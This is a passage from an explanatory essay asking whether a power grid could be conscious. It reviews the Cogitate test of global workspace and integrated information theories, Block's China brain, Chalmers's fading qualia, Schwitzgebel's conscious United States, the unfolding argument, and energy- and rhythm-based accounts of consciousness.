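These applications to the grid are only as reliable as the theories behind them, and researchers have mostly gathered evidence for each theory separately. The Cogitate collaboration therefore tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory (IIT) in the same people. Supporters of both theories helped to design the study and agreed in advance which results would count against them, but the data were collected and analysed by teams committed to neither theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

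The study included 256 people. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which stayed on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. In each block, participants watched for two targets, such as one face and one object. This made two categories relevant to the task and the other two irrelevant, so the researchers could check whether brain activity reflected what people saw or only what they had to do.

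| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | IIT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back of the cortex holds it, and adding prefrontal data doesn't help |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Brief prefrontal activity when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture lasts |
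| Which areas act together? | Brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas | Sustained links among visual areas |

Workspace theory's most serious failure was its prediction about the moment a picture disappeared. A person's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace should have updated. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted responses at both appearance and disappearance. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same method detected such double responses in visual areas. Prefrontal electrical activity also carried little information about what people saw. A computer could use it to tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with more than 95% for activity at the back of the cortex. The computer couldn't tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was pointing, although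 participants could plainly see this.

IIT failed its main prediction about connections, because the researchers found brief links among visual areas but not the sustained synchrony that the theory's supporters expected. The theory passed the agreed test on duration, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. But information about a face's orientation faded after about half a second, even when the face remained visible. Only 12 of the electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, which slightly weakens the evidence against the prediction about connections.

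Workspace theory also failed the planned test of connections. Using a different measure as an exploratory check, the researchers did find brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, as the theory predicted. Results chosen after the planned test has failed deserve less weight, but they are a reason to investigate further.

The pictures were always clearly visible, so the study lacks the comparison between seeing and not seeing that Doerig and colleagues' first criterion requires. Some of the information at the back of the cortex may therefore reflect unconscious processing. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they wanted to challenge the theories, not to find the brain activity behind consciousness. If some activity is necessary for experience according to a theory, a vivid experience without that activity counts against the theory.

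The failures also affect theories that the study wasn't designed to test. Some higher-order theorists think that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, and they now have to explain why the study found so little of that content there. Others think that the prefrontal cortex only makes content held elsewhere in the brain conscious, which is easier to reconcile with the results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the larger lesson is about measurement, because several theories make the same predictions about the same parts of the brain.

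Ferrante and colleagues tested predictions about where and when activity should occur in a human brain, so their results have limited relevance to power grids. They acknowledge that the computational idea behind either theory is difficult to test directly. Supporters of workspace theory could place the workspace in other brain areas and still claim that broadcast produces consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further comparison of the two theories, in monkeys and mice. That comparison would show whether the predictions hold in other mammals, but not whether a workspace made of computers and power lines would feel anything.

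## Would a country-sized network organised like a brain be conscious?

If the grid lacks experience because it has the wrong organisation, a network of the same size with the right organisation should have experience. Nobody can build one to test this, but philosophers have imagined several, mostly made of people instead of power lines. Their conclusions depend on whether the network only has to behave like a brain, needs a counterpart for every neuron, or even needs the same physical pattern of causes and effects.

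### Putnam's machine tables

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of its brain. A functional state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that the brains of a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal are in different physical states. Both animals could still have a state that is caused by lack of food, makes them look for food, and ends when they eat.

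Putnam described such patterns with a machine table. For each combination of state and input, the table gives the probabilities of what the system will do and which state comes next. The philosopher Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) includes a simple table, without probabilities, for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
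|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

State 2 amounts to having already received a nickel, but the table doesn't specify what that state physically is. It could be the position of a lever, a charge in a circuit or the memory of a clerk behind a counter.

A system that feels pain would need a far more complicated table. Putnam expected it to include something like an order of preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and damage sensors whose signals the system strongly prefers to avoid. The grid has rough equivalents of some of these, though this comparison is an inference. Protective relays detect dangerous currents, and dispatch software selects cheap and safe combinations of plants, but the grid learns very little. Putnam never wrote out the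 required table, so his theory can't settle whether the grid's table is close enough.

Putnam also stipulated that a thing that can feel pain cannot be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain. If this condition forbids even one such part, it excludes a grid that includes its human operators but not a fully automatic one.

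Block objects that this strict reading also excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites. A milder version would exclude a system only if parts with minds were crucial to its organisation. Block rejects that version too. He imagines intelligent creatures much smaller than an electron, who build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like carbon, oxygen and other elements. A human colonist who eats food grown from this matter will consist mostly of spaceships after a few years. Her synapses work as before, so Block thinks she can still feel pain, even though her body now depends on the creatures flying the ships.

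### Block's nation

Block's best-known example challenges functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind. He starts with an artificial body that has a group of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, lights show the inputs, and buttons move the body. Each man has one job. For example, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M if it shows G and a particular light comes on. Together they carry out the machine table of a human being.

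Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion at the time. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the current state, and the system controls the body for an hour. If pain is just a state in the table, the nation as a whole can be in pain, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block doubts that this system would have any felt experience. He calls this the absent qualia argument, qualia being the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience.

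He doesn't think it matters that the nation would be slow. We might meet intelligent beings who seem almost motionless to us, and learn from time-lapse films that they hold conversations. He also doesn't think it matters that the simulation lasts only an hour, because a system's organisation depends on how it *would* respond to any input, including inputs it never receives.

The number of people is a more serious problem. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that the job would take at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. Counting the possible inputs to one eye gives a figure of this size. An eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and if each is either on or off, they have 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or roughly 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The table needs at least one entry for each combination, and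 Block gives each person one entry. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody can picture this population, and we may learn little about it from an intuition about a billion people with radios.

But the objection depends on how Block divides the work among people. In later versions of the story, each person plays the role of a neuron. That would take about 86 billion people, roughly ten times the world's population, which is impractical but easy enough to imagine. This version also copies much more of the brain, because it includes which parts affect which others, while a machine table treats the whole system as being in one state at a time.

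### Is the intuition about the nation reliable?

Many people reply that intuition is a poor guide here. Block agrees that intuitions can be wrong, and he admits that a brain, which he calls a lump of quivering grey stuff, seems no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. But he argues that we know brains can have experiences because each of us has a brain and has experiences, whereas we have no such evidence about nations.

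The nation's behaviour is weak evidence that it is conscious. If its artificial body screams, the best explanation is that its designers copied a human being who would scream. We can't explain our own screams this way, because nobody designed human beings to imitate anything.

Block's answer justifies treating brains and nations differently and leaves our original doubt about the nation in place, but it doesn't show that the nation lacks experience. He in effect concedes this, because his rule is to reject a theory with an absurd consequence only if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence and no good reason to believe the theory. An independent reason to think that the right organisation produces experience would therefore weaken his case considerably.

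He also suggests that the intuition may come from a real difference in organisation. The colonist made of spaceships keeps her human psychology and working synapses, while the nation might share only a machine table with us. If that difference is the source, the intuition would be weaker for a nation whose members copied a brain neuron by neuron.

### Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to supply the independent reason by defending a principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind.

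He specifies a functional organisation by giving the number of components, each one's possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. This description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain. Two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a sleeping twin might have the same wiring as a waking one but not the same experience.

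The fading qualia argument starts by assuming the opposite of what Chalmers wants to show.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn you into the copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. Your organisation, and so your behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. You have rich experiences at the start and none at the end, so your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.
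4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law has such jumps and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for one.
5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe would see a faint pink but sincerely describe the players' uniforms as bright red. He would be thoughtful and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
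6. Since both outcomes are implausible, the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

The copy might still have different experiences from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. The dancing qualia argument addresses this. If you compare the brain at every 10% of the replacement, at least two neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps aren't enough to get from red to blue. Surgeons could install the later version's extra chips in the earlier one as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But your organisation would stay the same, so you would never say or think that anything had changed, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers considers this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake.

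Chalmers extends the reasoning to Block's nation by replacing each neuron with a person instead of a chip. The person could be tiny, or of normal size and equipped with a radio. The intermediate cases raise the same difficulty, so he concludes that a population organised like a brain, down to the level of individual neurons, would be conscious. The experiences would belong to the whole system rather than to the people keeping it running.

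### Could experience change without anyone noticing?

Both arguments rely on the claim that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in her experience. This is very plausible in ordinary life. People who are falling asleep lose experience gradually, but their judgement and reactions fade too. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is intact.

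The chips guarantee what the person will say and judge. Chalmers points out that nobody needs to carry out the switching experiment, because the volunteer would certainly report a constant red. He adds that this report would be evidence for his principle and hard to dispute. This seems to overstate the report's value as evidence, because the volunteer would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed. Similarly, if a mechanic disconnects a car's fuel gauge and attaches a motor that moves the needle exactly as before, the driver can't tell from a steady needle whether the tank has a leak.

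Chalmers's better defence is that the same worry would apply to ordinary brains, whose molecules change constantly while their organisation stays much the same. If experience could change without a change in organisation, ours might be changing from moment to moment without our noticing. To avoid this conclusion, someone who thinks that material matters has to name a property that neurons keep through these changes and chips lack. Some researchers propose one, usually connected with life.

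The philosopher John Searle imagined what it would be like to have your neurons replaced by chips. You feel yourself going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that the system has no place for your new belief that you are going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are producing the belief. This argument is convincing if every belief depends on some pattern of brain activity, as most philosophers and scientists assume.

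Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, relies partly on the idea that consciousness is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, some systems may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. If Joe is one of them, he doesn't definitely have a faint pink experience that he mistakes for bright red. This helps with the middle of the series, but any version of Joe who is definitely conscious and has lost much of his experience still needs to be accounted for. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) targets the switching case and concludes that the gap in the argument can't be closed.

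Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) can reject the argument at a different point. Because of the theory's exclusion rule, they already accept that a tiny physical change can suddenly split one experience into two, so a sudden loss of experience during the replacement is not a further problem for them.

Chalmers presents his arguments as a comparison of how plausible the alternatives are, and doesn't claim to have proved the principle. They do show that denying it is harder to defend than it first appears, because anyone who thinks that a perfect functional copy would feel nothing has to accept either a sudden loss of experience, a rational person who is badly mistaken about her own mind, or cases with no definite answer.

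### A grid that copied a brain

The principle of organisational invariance does not support the view that the actual grid is conscious. It applies only to systems that share the fine-grained organisation of something conscious, and the grid doesn't share a brain's. A governor responds mainly to one quantity, frequency, while a neuron in the cortex responds to particular combinations of signals from about a thousand others. The fading qualia argument doesn't apply to the grid because surgeons couldn't turn a brain into a power grid while preserving the brain's organisation. The principle doesn't show that the grid is unconscious either, because a system might be conscious with a different organisation from ours.

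One can adapt Block's story to the grid, however. If each of its 145 million customers had an electronic meter with enough computing power, every meter could simulate about 600 of a brain's neurons and exchange messages with other meters whenever its neurons would have signalled to theirs. An artificial body would supply the inputs and carry out the outputs. (This version is an inference from Block's and Chalmers's examples.)

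On Chalmers's view, such a network would be conscious. It might run more slowly than a brain, and his switching argument doesn't apply directly to systems that run at different speeds. But he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change what an experience is like. The network could use the present grid's generators and lines to supply the same electricity to the same customers. The only relevant change would be in how the meters affected one another.

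The power lines would contribute little to this mind beyond energy. If the meters ran on batteries and communicated by radio, the simulation could continue during a blackout. The network would be as large as the grid and organised like a brain, but the flow of electricity between power plants would still be organised very differently.

### Schwitzgebel's United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the actual United States, with its people going about their ordinary business rather than copying a brain, already has what materialists usually require for consciousness. Materialists, as he describes them, think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised and not because of an immaterial soul.

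Schwitzgebel notes that most materialists think rabbits are conscious. He argues that they should also accept that intelligent aliens could be conscious, even if their bodies were very unlike ours. One of his examples is a sea creature whose brain is spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light. Another looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons, and it enjoys Shakespeare although no single insect understands a word. If such creatures are conscious, the parts of a conscious being can be physically separate and can themselves be animals. Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the relevant features at least as much as a rabbit does.

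- **Information exchange.** A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with some 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one counts 1 in 300 of these cells as receiving information from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴.
- **Flexible pursuit of goals.** The country responds to threats and opportunities. Its army sees a mountain and goes around it.
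- **Self-monitoring.** The Census Bureau counts the population, and the Pentagon monitors its own actions.
- **Communication.** The State Department announces the country's positions, and other countries respond.
- **Self-maintenance.** Farmers, doctors, soldiers and builders keep the whole going, and roads carry food to those who don't grow it.
- **A history.** The country's representations have developed through long contact with the world around it, which some philosophers think a state needs in order to be about anything.

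The comparison of connections is the weakest part of the argument. Millions of people may watch the same broadcast, so many of these connections carry the same information. The choice of 1 in 300 is also largely arbitrary. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity isn't enough and that the information has to guide coordinated behaviour. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other features.

### Why people count as parts

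Schwitzgebel defines the United States as a concrete thing, spread out in space, with people as some or all of its parts, roughly as cells are parts of a body. His argument depends on this definition because people do most of the perceiving, deciding and communicating that he attributes to the country. If people were outside users of the country, as drivers are of a road, it would have few of these abilities.

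The philosopher Fred Dretske objected in correspondence that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury doesn't represent temperature to itself just because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that the citizens are part of the country, so its representations don't depend on outsiders.

Chalmers suggested in correspondence, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. If two people sat inside a robot and discussed how to steer it, few would think the robot had a mind in addition to theirs. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two, and that much of a rabbit's perception also takes place within specialised parts of its brain. But each part of a rabbit's visual system is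 much less capable than the rabbit, whereas a citizen can do many things that the country can't do without her. This makes Chalmers's suggestion quite a promising way to resist the conclusion that the country is conscious, although nobody has worked out exactly how much of a system's abilities must come from the relations between its parts for it to be conscious.

### Can one mind contain others?

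Another way to resist the conclusion is to restrict nesting, in which one conscious being is part of another. Putnam's clause about swarms does this, and so does IIT's exclusion rule. Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam gives no argument for his clause. He argues against the exclusion rule by imagining an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. Under the rule, one extra postal vote would at some point make every voter unconscious, without any of them behaving differently.

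François Kammerer offers a narrower restriction in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group isn't conscious if it behaves like a conscious being only because some of its members consciously represent the group and what it should do. The United States acts as it does because American officials think about what it should do, so the restriction excludes it. The insects in the mammoth don't know they are part of it, so the mammoth can still be conscious. The restriction also explains why a car with a driver doesn't have a mind in addition to the driver's.

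Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls Kammerer's argument the best defence of such a principle he has seen, but raises several problems. One concerns an imagined worker, Leo, who manages video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of the sea floor. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because the group would otherwise lose sight of that area. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so under Kammerer's rule that part of the group's visual experience would disappear until he feels better on Thursday, even though the video feeds and everything the group does with them stay the same all week.

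Kammerer could use a stronger sense of "necessary", requiring that the job be impossible without such thoughts. But Schwitzgebel points out that Kammerer's theory already allows unconscious systems to do very complicated jobs, so perhaps no job would qualify. Schwitzgebel also questions Kammerer's appeal to simplicity, the idea that we needn't explain a group's behaviour by a group mind if the members' minds already explain it. We could equally explain a person's behaviour by her cells, but we don't conclude from this that she has no mind.

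These problems show that it is hard to state a good rule against nesting. Any positive reason to think that the United States is conscious still has to come from its resemblance to rabbits and aliens. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the country is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better criterion, or given a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

### The nation and its wires

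The argument carries over poorly to the power grid. Schwitzgebel leaves open in the earlier paper whether roads and computers belong to the country or to its surroundings. His later best guess includes people and their artefacts, especially computers, but leaves out land and unharvested crops. On that description the grid would probably be part of the United States. But a part of a conscious being needn't be conscious. A person's arteries supply her brain with energy, and few people think that the arteries have experiences of their own. (Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss the grid, so this comparison is an inference.)

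Without people, the grid lacks most of the features on his list. It doesn't negotiate with other countries, count its own parts or change its goals when circumstances change. Its control systems monitor the network and keep its frequency steady, but these abilities are far narrower than those a rabbit uses to find food, recognise a fox and learn which places to avoid. Someone could therefore accept that the United States is conscious and still deny that the grid is.

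Schwitzgebel asks why we should be certain that the United States isn't conscious. The same question applies to the power grid, and it raises some doubt about the argument that the grid shows complexity isn't enough for consciousness. But it is easier to deny consciousness to the grid than to the United States, because the grid shares fewer features with the animals and people we take to be conscious, so the denial doesn't have to rest only on how strange a conscious grid would be.

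### The unfolding argument

A system could match a brain's behaviour without sharing its organisation. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this possibility against IIT, recurrent processing theory and any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure, meaning a pattern of physical influence among parts. The argument has four premises.

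1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report, or on measurements known to go along with their reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment based on those reports can distinguish them.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

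The name comes from unfolding a loop into a row of copies, as in the earlier example, where ten steps of feedback become ten layers. A magnetic pulse to the brain does not affect the argument, because Doerig and colleagues count it as another input.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that a system's causal structure need not match the evidence of its consciousness. A feed-forward network with a Φ of zero could give all the reports of an awake person, and a network with an enormous Φ could behave like someone in dreamless sleep. If behaviour decides which of them is conscious, theories based on causal structure are false. If supporters of these theories insist that the feed-forward network feels nothing, Doerig and colleagues object that their only reason is the theory itself, which puts the theory outside science.

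*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network of four units connected in loops with a feed-forward chain. For every input, both have exactly the same probability of each output two steps later, but the first has an integrated information of 0.28 bits and the second has none. Setting this input and reading this output can't show which network is integrated, however many trials are run. Recording a single unit inside can tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

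Scientists can therefore discover a system's causal structure by recording what happens inside it, but they can't learn from the recording whether that structure affects experience. The unfolding argument is strongest on this point, and it applies to a power grid as much as to a robot. Even if scientists knew everything about how generators affect one another, they couldn't tell from that whether this kind of influence produces experience.

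The argument counts only against theories for which the physical pattern matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that many different causal structures can carry out the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. One could read recurrent processing theory as requiring only an algorithm with feedback, in which case a feed-forward copy might not be a counterexample. Global workspace theory allows an even looser reading. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), one could treat the workspace as a pure function that even a giant table of inputs and outputs could carry out. Chalmers's principle is stricter. It doesn't imply that a feed-forward copy shares the original's experiences, because the copy has different components and different dependencies between them.

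### How defenders of IIT reply

IIT's supporters had described feed-forward copies before Doerig and colleagues did, and they don't think the copies count against the theory. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch say that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in people and other organisms that evolved by natural selection, but deny that any test of behaviour could settle whether something is conscious.

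This gives them a reason to reject the charge of circularity, since they propose to test their theory on people before extending it to other systems. Nobody has found a human with a feed-forward brain, so the copies are hypothetical exceptions, not failed predictions. Doerig and colleagues would answer that results from people can't support the theory if a system without the required structure would produce the same results. But most sciences face a version of this problem. Even if someone built a machine that mimicked every outward sign of a fever, doctors would still be right to explain fevers by what happens in bodies.

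The comparison is limited because doctors can examine the machine and confirm that it isn't ill, but no such test exists for whether a feed-forward copy is conscious. Human data can support IIT as an explanation of human consciousness, but they give much weaker support to its claim that a copy with a different structure would have no experience.

Some defenders of IIT appeal to first-person experience, which each of us has without relying on anyone's report. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT leaves experience with no influence on what people say about it. If so, we can't trust reports of experience, including those on which IIT's axioms rest. A supporter could answer that each person can check the axioms against her own experience, but supporters would still have to rely on these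 untrustworthy reports to compare their results.

The dispute affects whether a network of meters that copies a brain would be conscious. Suppose engineers built two versions. In one, each meter runs ordinary software that calculates what 600 neurons would do. In the other, each meter contains 600 small devices that physically act on one another as neurons do. If connected to artificial bodies, both networks would describe the same toothache, so their descriptions could not settle the dispute. Chalmers would expect both to feel it. Tononi and Koch would expect the software version to break up into many tiny systems, and would say that only the version with neuron-like devices could form a large conscious whole.

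## Energy flow and living self-maintenance

Neither version of the meter network would be alive, even though both would produce reports of a toothache. Some researchers think being alive could matter more to consciousness than the pattern of signals. They look for something a brain physically does that a power grid or a computer doesn't, such as organising its energy in a certain way or keeping its own cells alive.

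### Pepperell's energy hypothesis

The way a brain organises its energy might be a better guide to consciousness than its total energy use, which is a poor guide, as the figures for sleep and seizures suggest. Pepperell, an artist and academic, develops this idea in his 2018 paper. He points out that brain scanners detect differences in electrical potential or changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons use more energy, but they don't detect information. He therefore describes the brain as an organ that processes energy, and treats information as a measure that researchers apply to it from outside.

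He describes energy as a kind of difference, of motion or tension. He thinks there is something it is like to be a rope under tension, and something different it is like to be the same rope when slack. But he denies that the rope is conscious, because in his view consciousness also requires energy to flow in loops, so that each part of the brain influences other parts and responds to them in turn.

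Pepperell's use of the phrase "something it is like" for a rope is confusing, because Nagel used the phrase to define consciousness. On Nagel's definition, if there is something it is like to be a rope, the rope is conscious. The same would be true of the power grid, whose cables hang under tension and whose rotors pull on each other. Pepperell must mean something weaker, but it is hard to see what the phrase could mean without experience. In his 2024 paper, he uses it in the ordinary way and says there is nothing it is like to be a system whose activity is too simple.

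His main illustration is video feedback. Someone connects a camera to a screen and points it at that screen, so the camera films the picture it has just produced. At first the screen shows a tunnel of screens within screens. Tilting the camera by 5 degrees turns each picture by 5 degrees relative to the one around it, so the tenth has turned by 50 degrees.

The camera's settings also make each copy brighter or darker. If each trip round the loop dims a spot by a tenth, the spot has about 35% of its brightness left after ten trips and soon vanishes. If each trip brightens it by a tenth, it reaches about 2.6 times its original brightness after ten trips, unless it hits the screen's limit first. With the right settings, small irregularities grow without overwhelming the picture, and the tunnel becomes a shifting pattern that neither the camera nor the screen would produce by itself. Pepperell,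 writing in The Conversation, compares this pattern to a kaleidoscope.

Pepperell suggests that something similar happens when signals circulate in the cortex. He got the idea partly from an LSD trip, during which he hallucinated patterns almost identical to those in the video system. The resemblance is weak evidence because many looping systems produce intricate patterns. He says himself that the video system is not conscious, so on his account a loop, a flow of energy and an elaborate pattern are not enough for consciousness. He thinks the brain's loops are different because they are vastly more complex.

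### A threshold without a number

In the 2024 paper, Pepperell turns this into the hypothesis that consciousness depends on how differentiated and integrated a nervous system's energy processing is, and describes three stages.

- The parts of a nervous system work separately. The system is unconscious, and a stimulus produces a simple, linear response, meaning that twice the push has twice the effect.
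- The parts exchange energy and coordinate over longer periods, but stay below a critical level of differentiation and integration. The system is still unconscious, and its response is less simple but still linear.
- The system reaches the critical level. It is now conscious, and a stimulus produces a complex, nonlinear response.

Pepperell doesn't discuss power grids, so applying these stages to one is an inference. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the US grid's average output is about 25 billion times that. The grid also has feedback and responds nonlinearly to large disturbances. Small changes in a generator's angle have roughly proportional effects, but the huge blackout of 2003 began with a single power line. If a complex, nonlinear response marks the third stage, the grid seems to have reached it.

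Limiting the hypothesis to nervous systems would exclude the grid but wouldn't explain what the grid lacks. Pepperell leaves open the possibility of conscious machines, and so suggests a wider question about which patterns of energy transfer produce experience in any material system.

The other way to exclude the grid is to say that it falls below the critical level. This is plausible if that level is close to what a human brain achieves. But Pepperell also thinks his hypothesis may explain how animals with far smaller brains can be conscious. A bee has about a million neurons. If bees are conscious, the critical level can't be higher than a bee's brain can reach, and nobody has shown that the grid falls below that. Pepperell gives neither a value for the threshold nor a formula for comparing a bee with a grid.

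Pepperell's threshold fits the finding that a person's brain activity becomes less complex when they lose consciousness. But Pepperell doesn't specify where the threshold lies, so it can't settle whether a power grid is conscious. It also doesn't explain why crossing it should produce an experience. Pepperell accepts that measuring the complexity of brain activity doesn't by itself explain this.

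### How the hypothesis could fail

Pepperell names two results that would undermine the hypothesis. One is a pair of nervous systems with equally complex energy processing, only one of which is conscious. Researchers could look for this by waking sleepers whose brain activity had been equally complex and asking what they had experienced. If some reported vivid dreams and others reported no experience, that would count against the hypothesis, although those who reported nothing might have forgotten their dreams.

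His working definition makes such a result harder to find. For experiments, he defines consciousness as an inner state of awareness that shows itself in a complex response to stimulation. A researcher who followed this definition strictly would tend to count any brain with a complex response as conscious, and so would rarely find complexity without consciousness, or the reverse. Reports from people who wake up are a better test because they don't depend on the measure of complexity.

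The other result would be a conscious system that processes no energy. The hypothesis conflicts on this point with integrated information theory, whose supporters accept that an inactive lattice of logic gates could be conscious. The disagreement is nearly impossible to test, since a system needs energy to report anything. It also doesn't bear on the power grid, which processes plenty of energy.

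### Rhythms across cell membranes

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal about particular electrical processes in living cells is easier to compare with the grid. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. Neurons fire brief spikes and release chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. Large parts of the brain also have slower electrical rhythms, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of vast numbers of cells. The rhythms influence when neurons fire, and the firing influences the rhythms.

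Godfrey-Smith thinks these rhythms probably contribute to consciousness by organising and unifying the signals between cells. The rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in people, flies, bees and octopuses. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from the rhythms in a fly's brain which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit to switch the fly's attention to an object it would normally find less interesting, the rhythms changed too.

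This shows a close association, but the rhythms could be a by-product of attention, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith finds experiments that change the rhythms more persuasive. In some studies, people did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. That suggests the rhythms contribute to brain function, although better memory isn't the same as more experience.

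The power grid's generators oscillate in step too. Godfrey-Smith doesn't mention grids, but he points out that pendulum clocks can also fall into step with each other, and nobody takes this as a sign of a mind.

In one respect, the grid is actually more like a brain than a computer is. A computer can calculate how a rhythm would develop without any part of the machine moving in that rhythm. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a suitable artificial system would need real rhythms, which would depend on the sizes and shapes of its parts. The grid has these. If one generator swings slightly against a much larger network, and damping is small enough to ignore, the swing equation gives the frequency of the swing as:

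$$f_{\text{swing}} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{K\cos\delta_0}{M}}$$

As before, $M$ is inertia and $K$ is the most power the connection can carry, while $\delta_0$ is the angle by which the generator normally leads the network. A rotor with four times the inertia swings half as fast, and a stronger connection makes it swing faster. Whole regions can also swing against each other. In August 1996, a swing that repeated about every four seconds grew until the western grid broke apart.

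The grid still lacks several features of the brain's rhythms. It has no counterpart to the spikes, which can carry different signals to particular cells while the rhythm affects many cells at once. Governors respond to the frequency and change it, but they all receive the same simple signal and can only add or remove power. The brain has many rhythms that come and go as a person falls asleep, wakes up or concentrates, whereas engineers try to hold the grid to one steady frequency and suppress other swings. A generator also has nothing like a cell membrane, and Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial brain would need something resembling membranes where its signals meet.

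He also has a more speculative argument, based on everyday experience rather than experiments. At any moment, your experience includes your mood, your energy level, background sounds, the feeling of your body and whatever you are paying attention to. He thinks that large-scale brain rhythms have the right form to explain this, because many things can modify them at once. Millions of appliances also affect the grid's frequency at once, but their effects merge into one number, whereas the sound of traffic and a bad mood remain distinct in experience. Nobody could tell from a slight fall in frequency whether people had switched on ovens or air conditioners.

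Spikes and rhythms together are probably not enough for consciousness. Jellyfish-like animals have both in a simple form, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that they are conscious. He suggests that other features of living cells may also matter, including the way each cell pursues its own goals.

### Cells that make themselves

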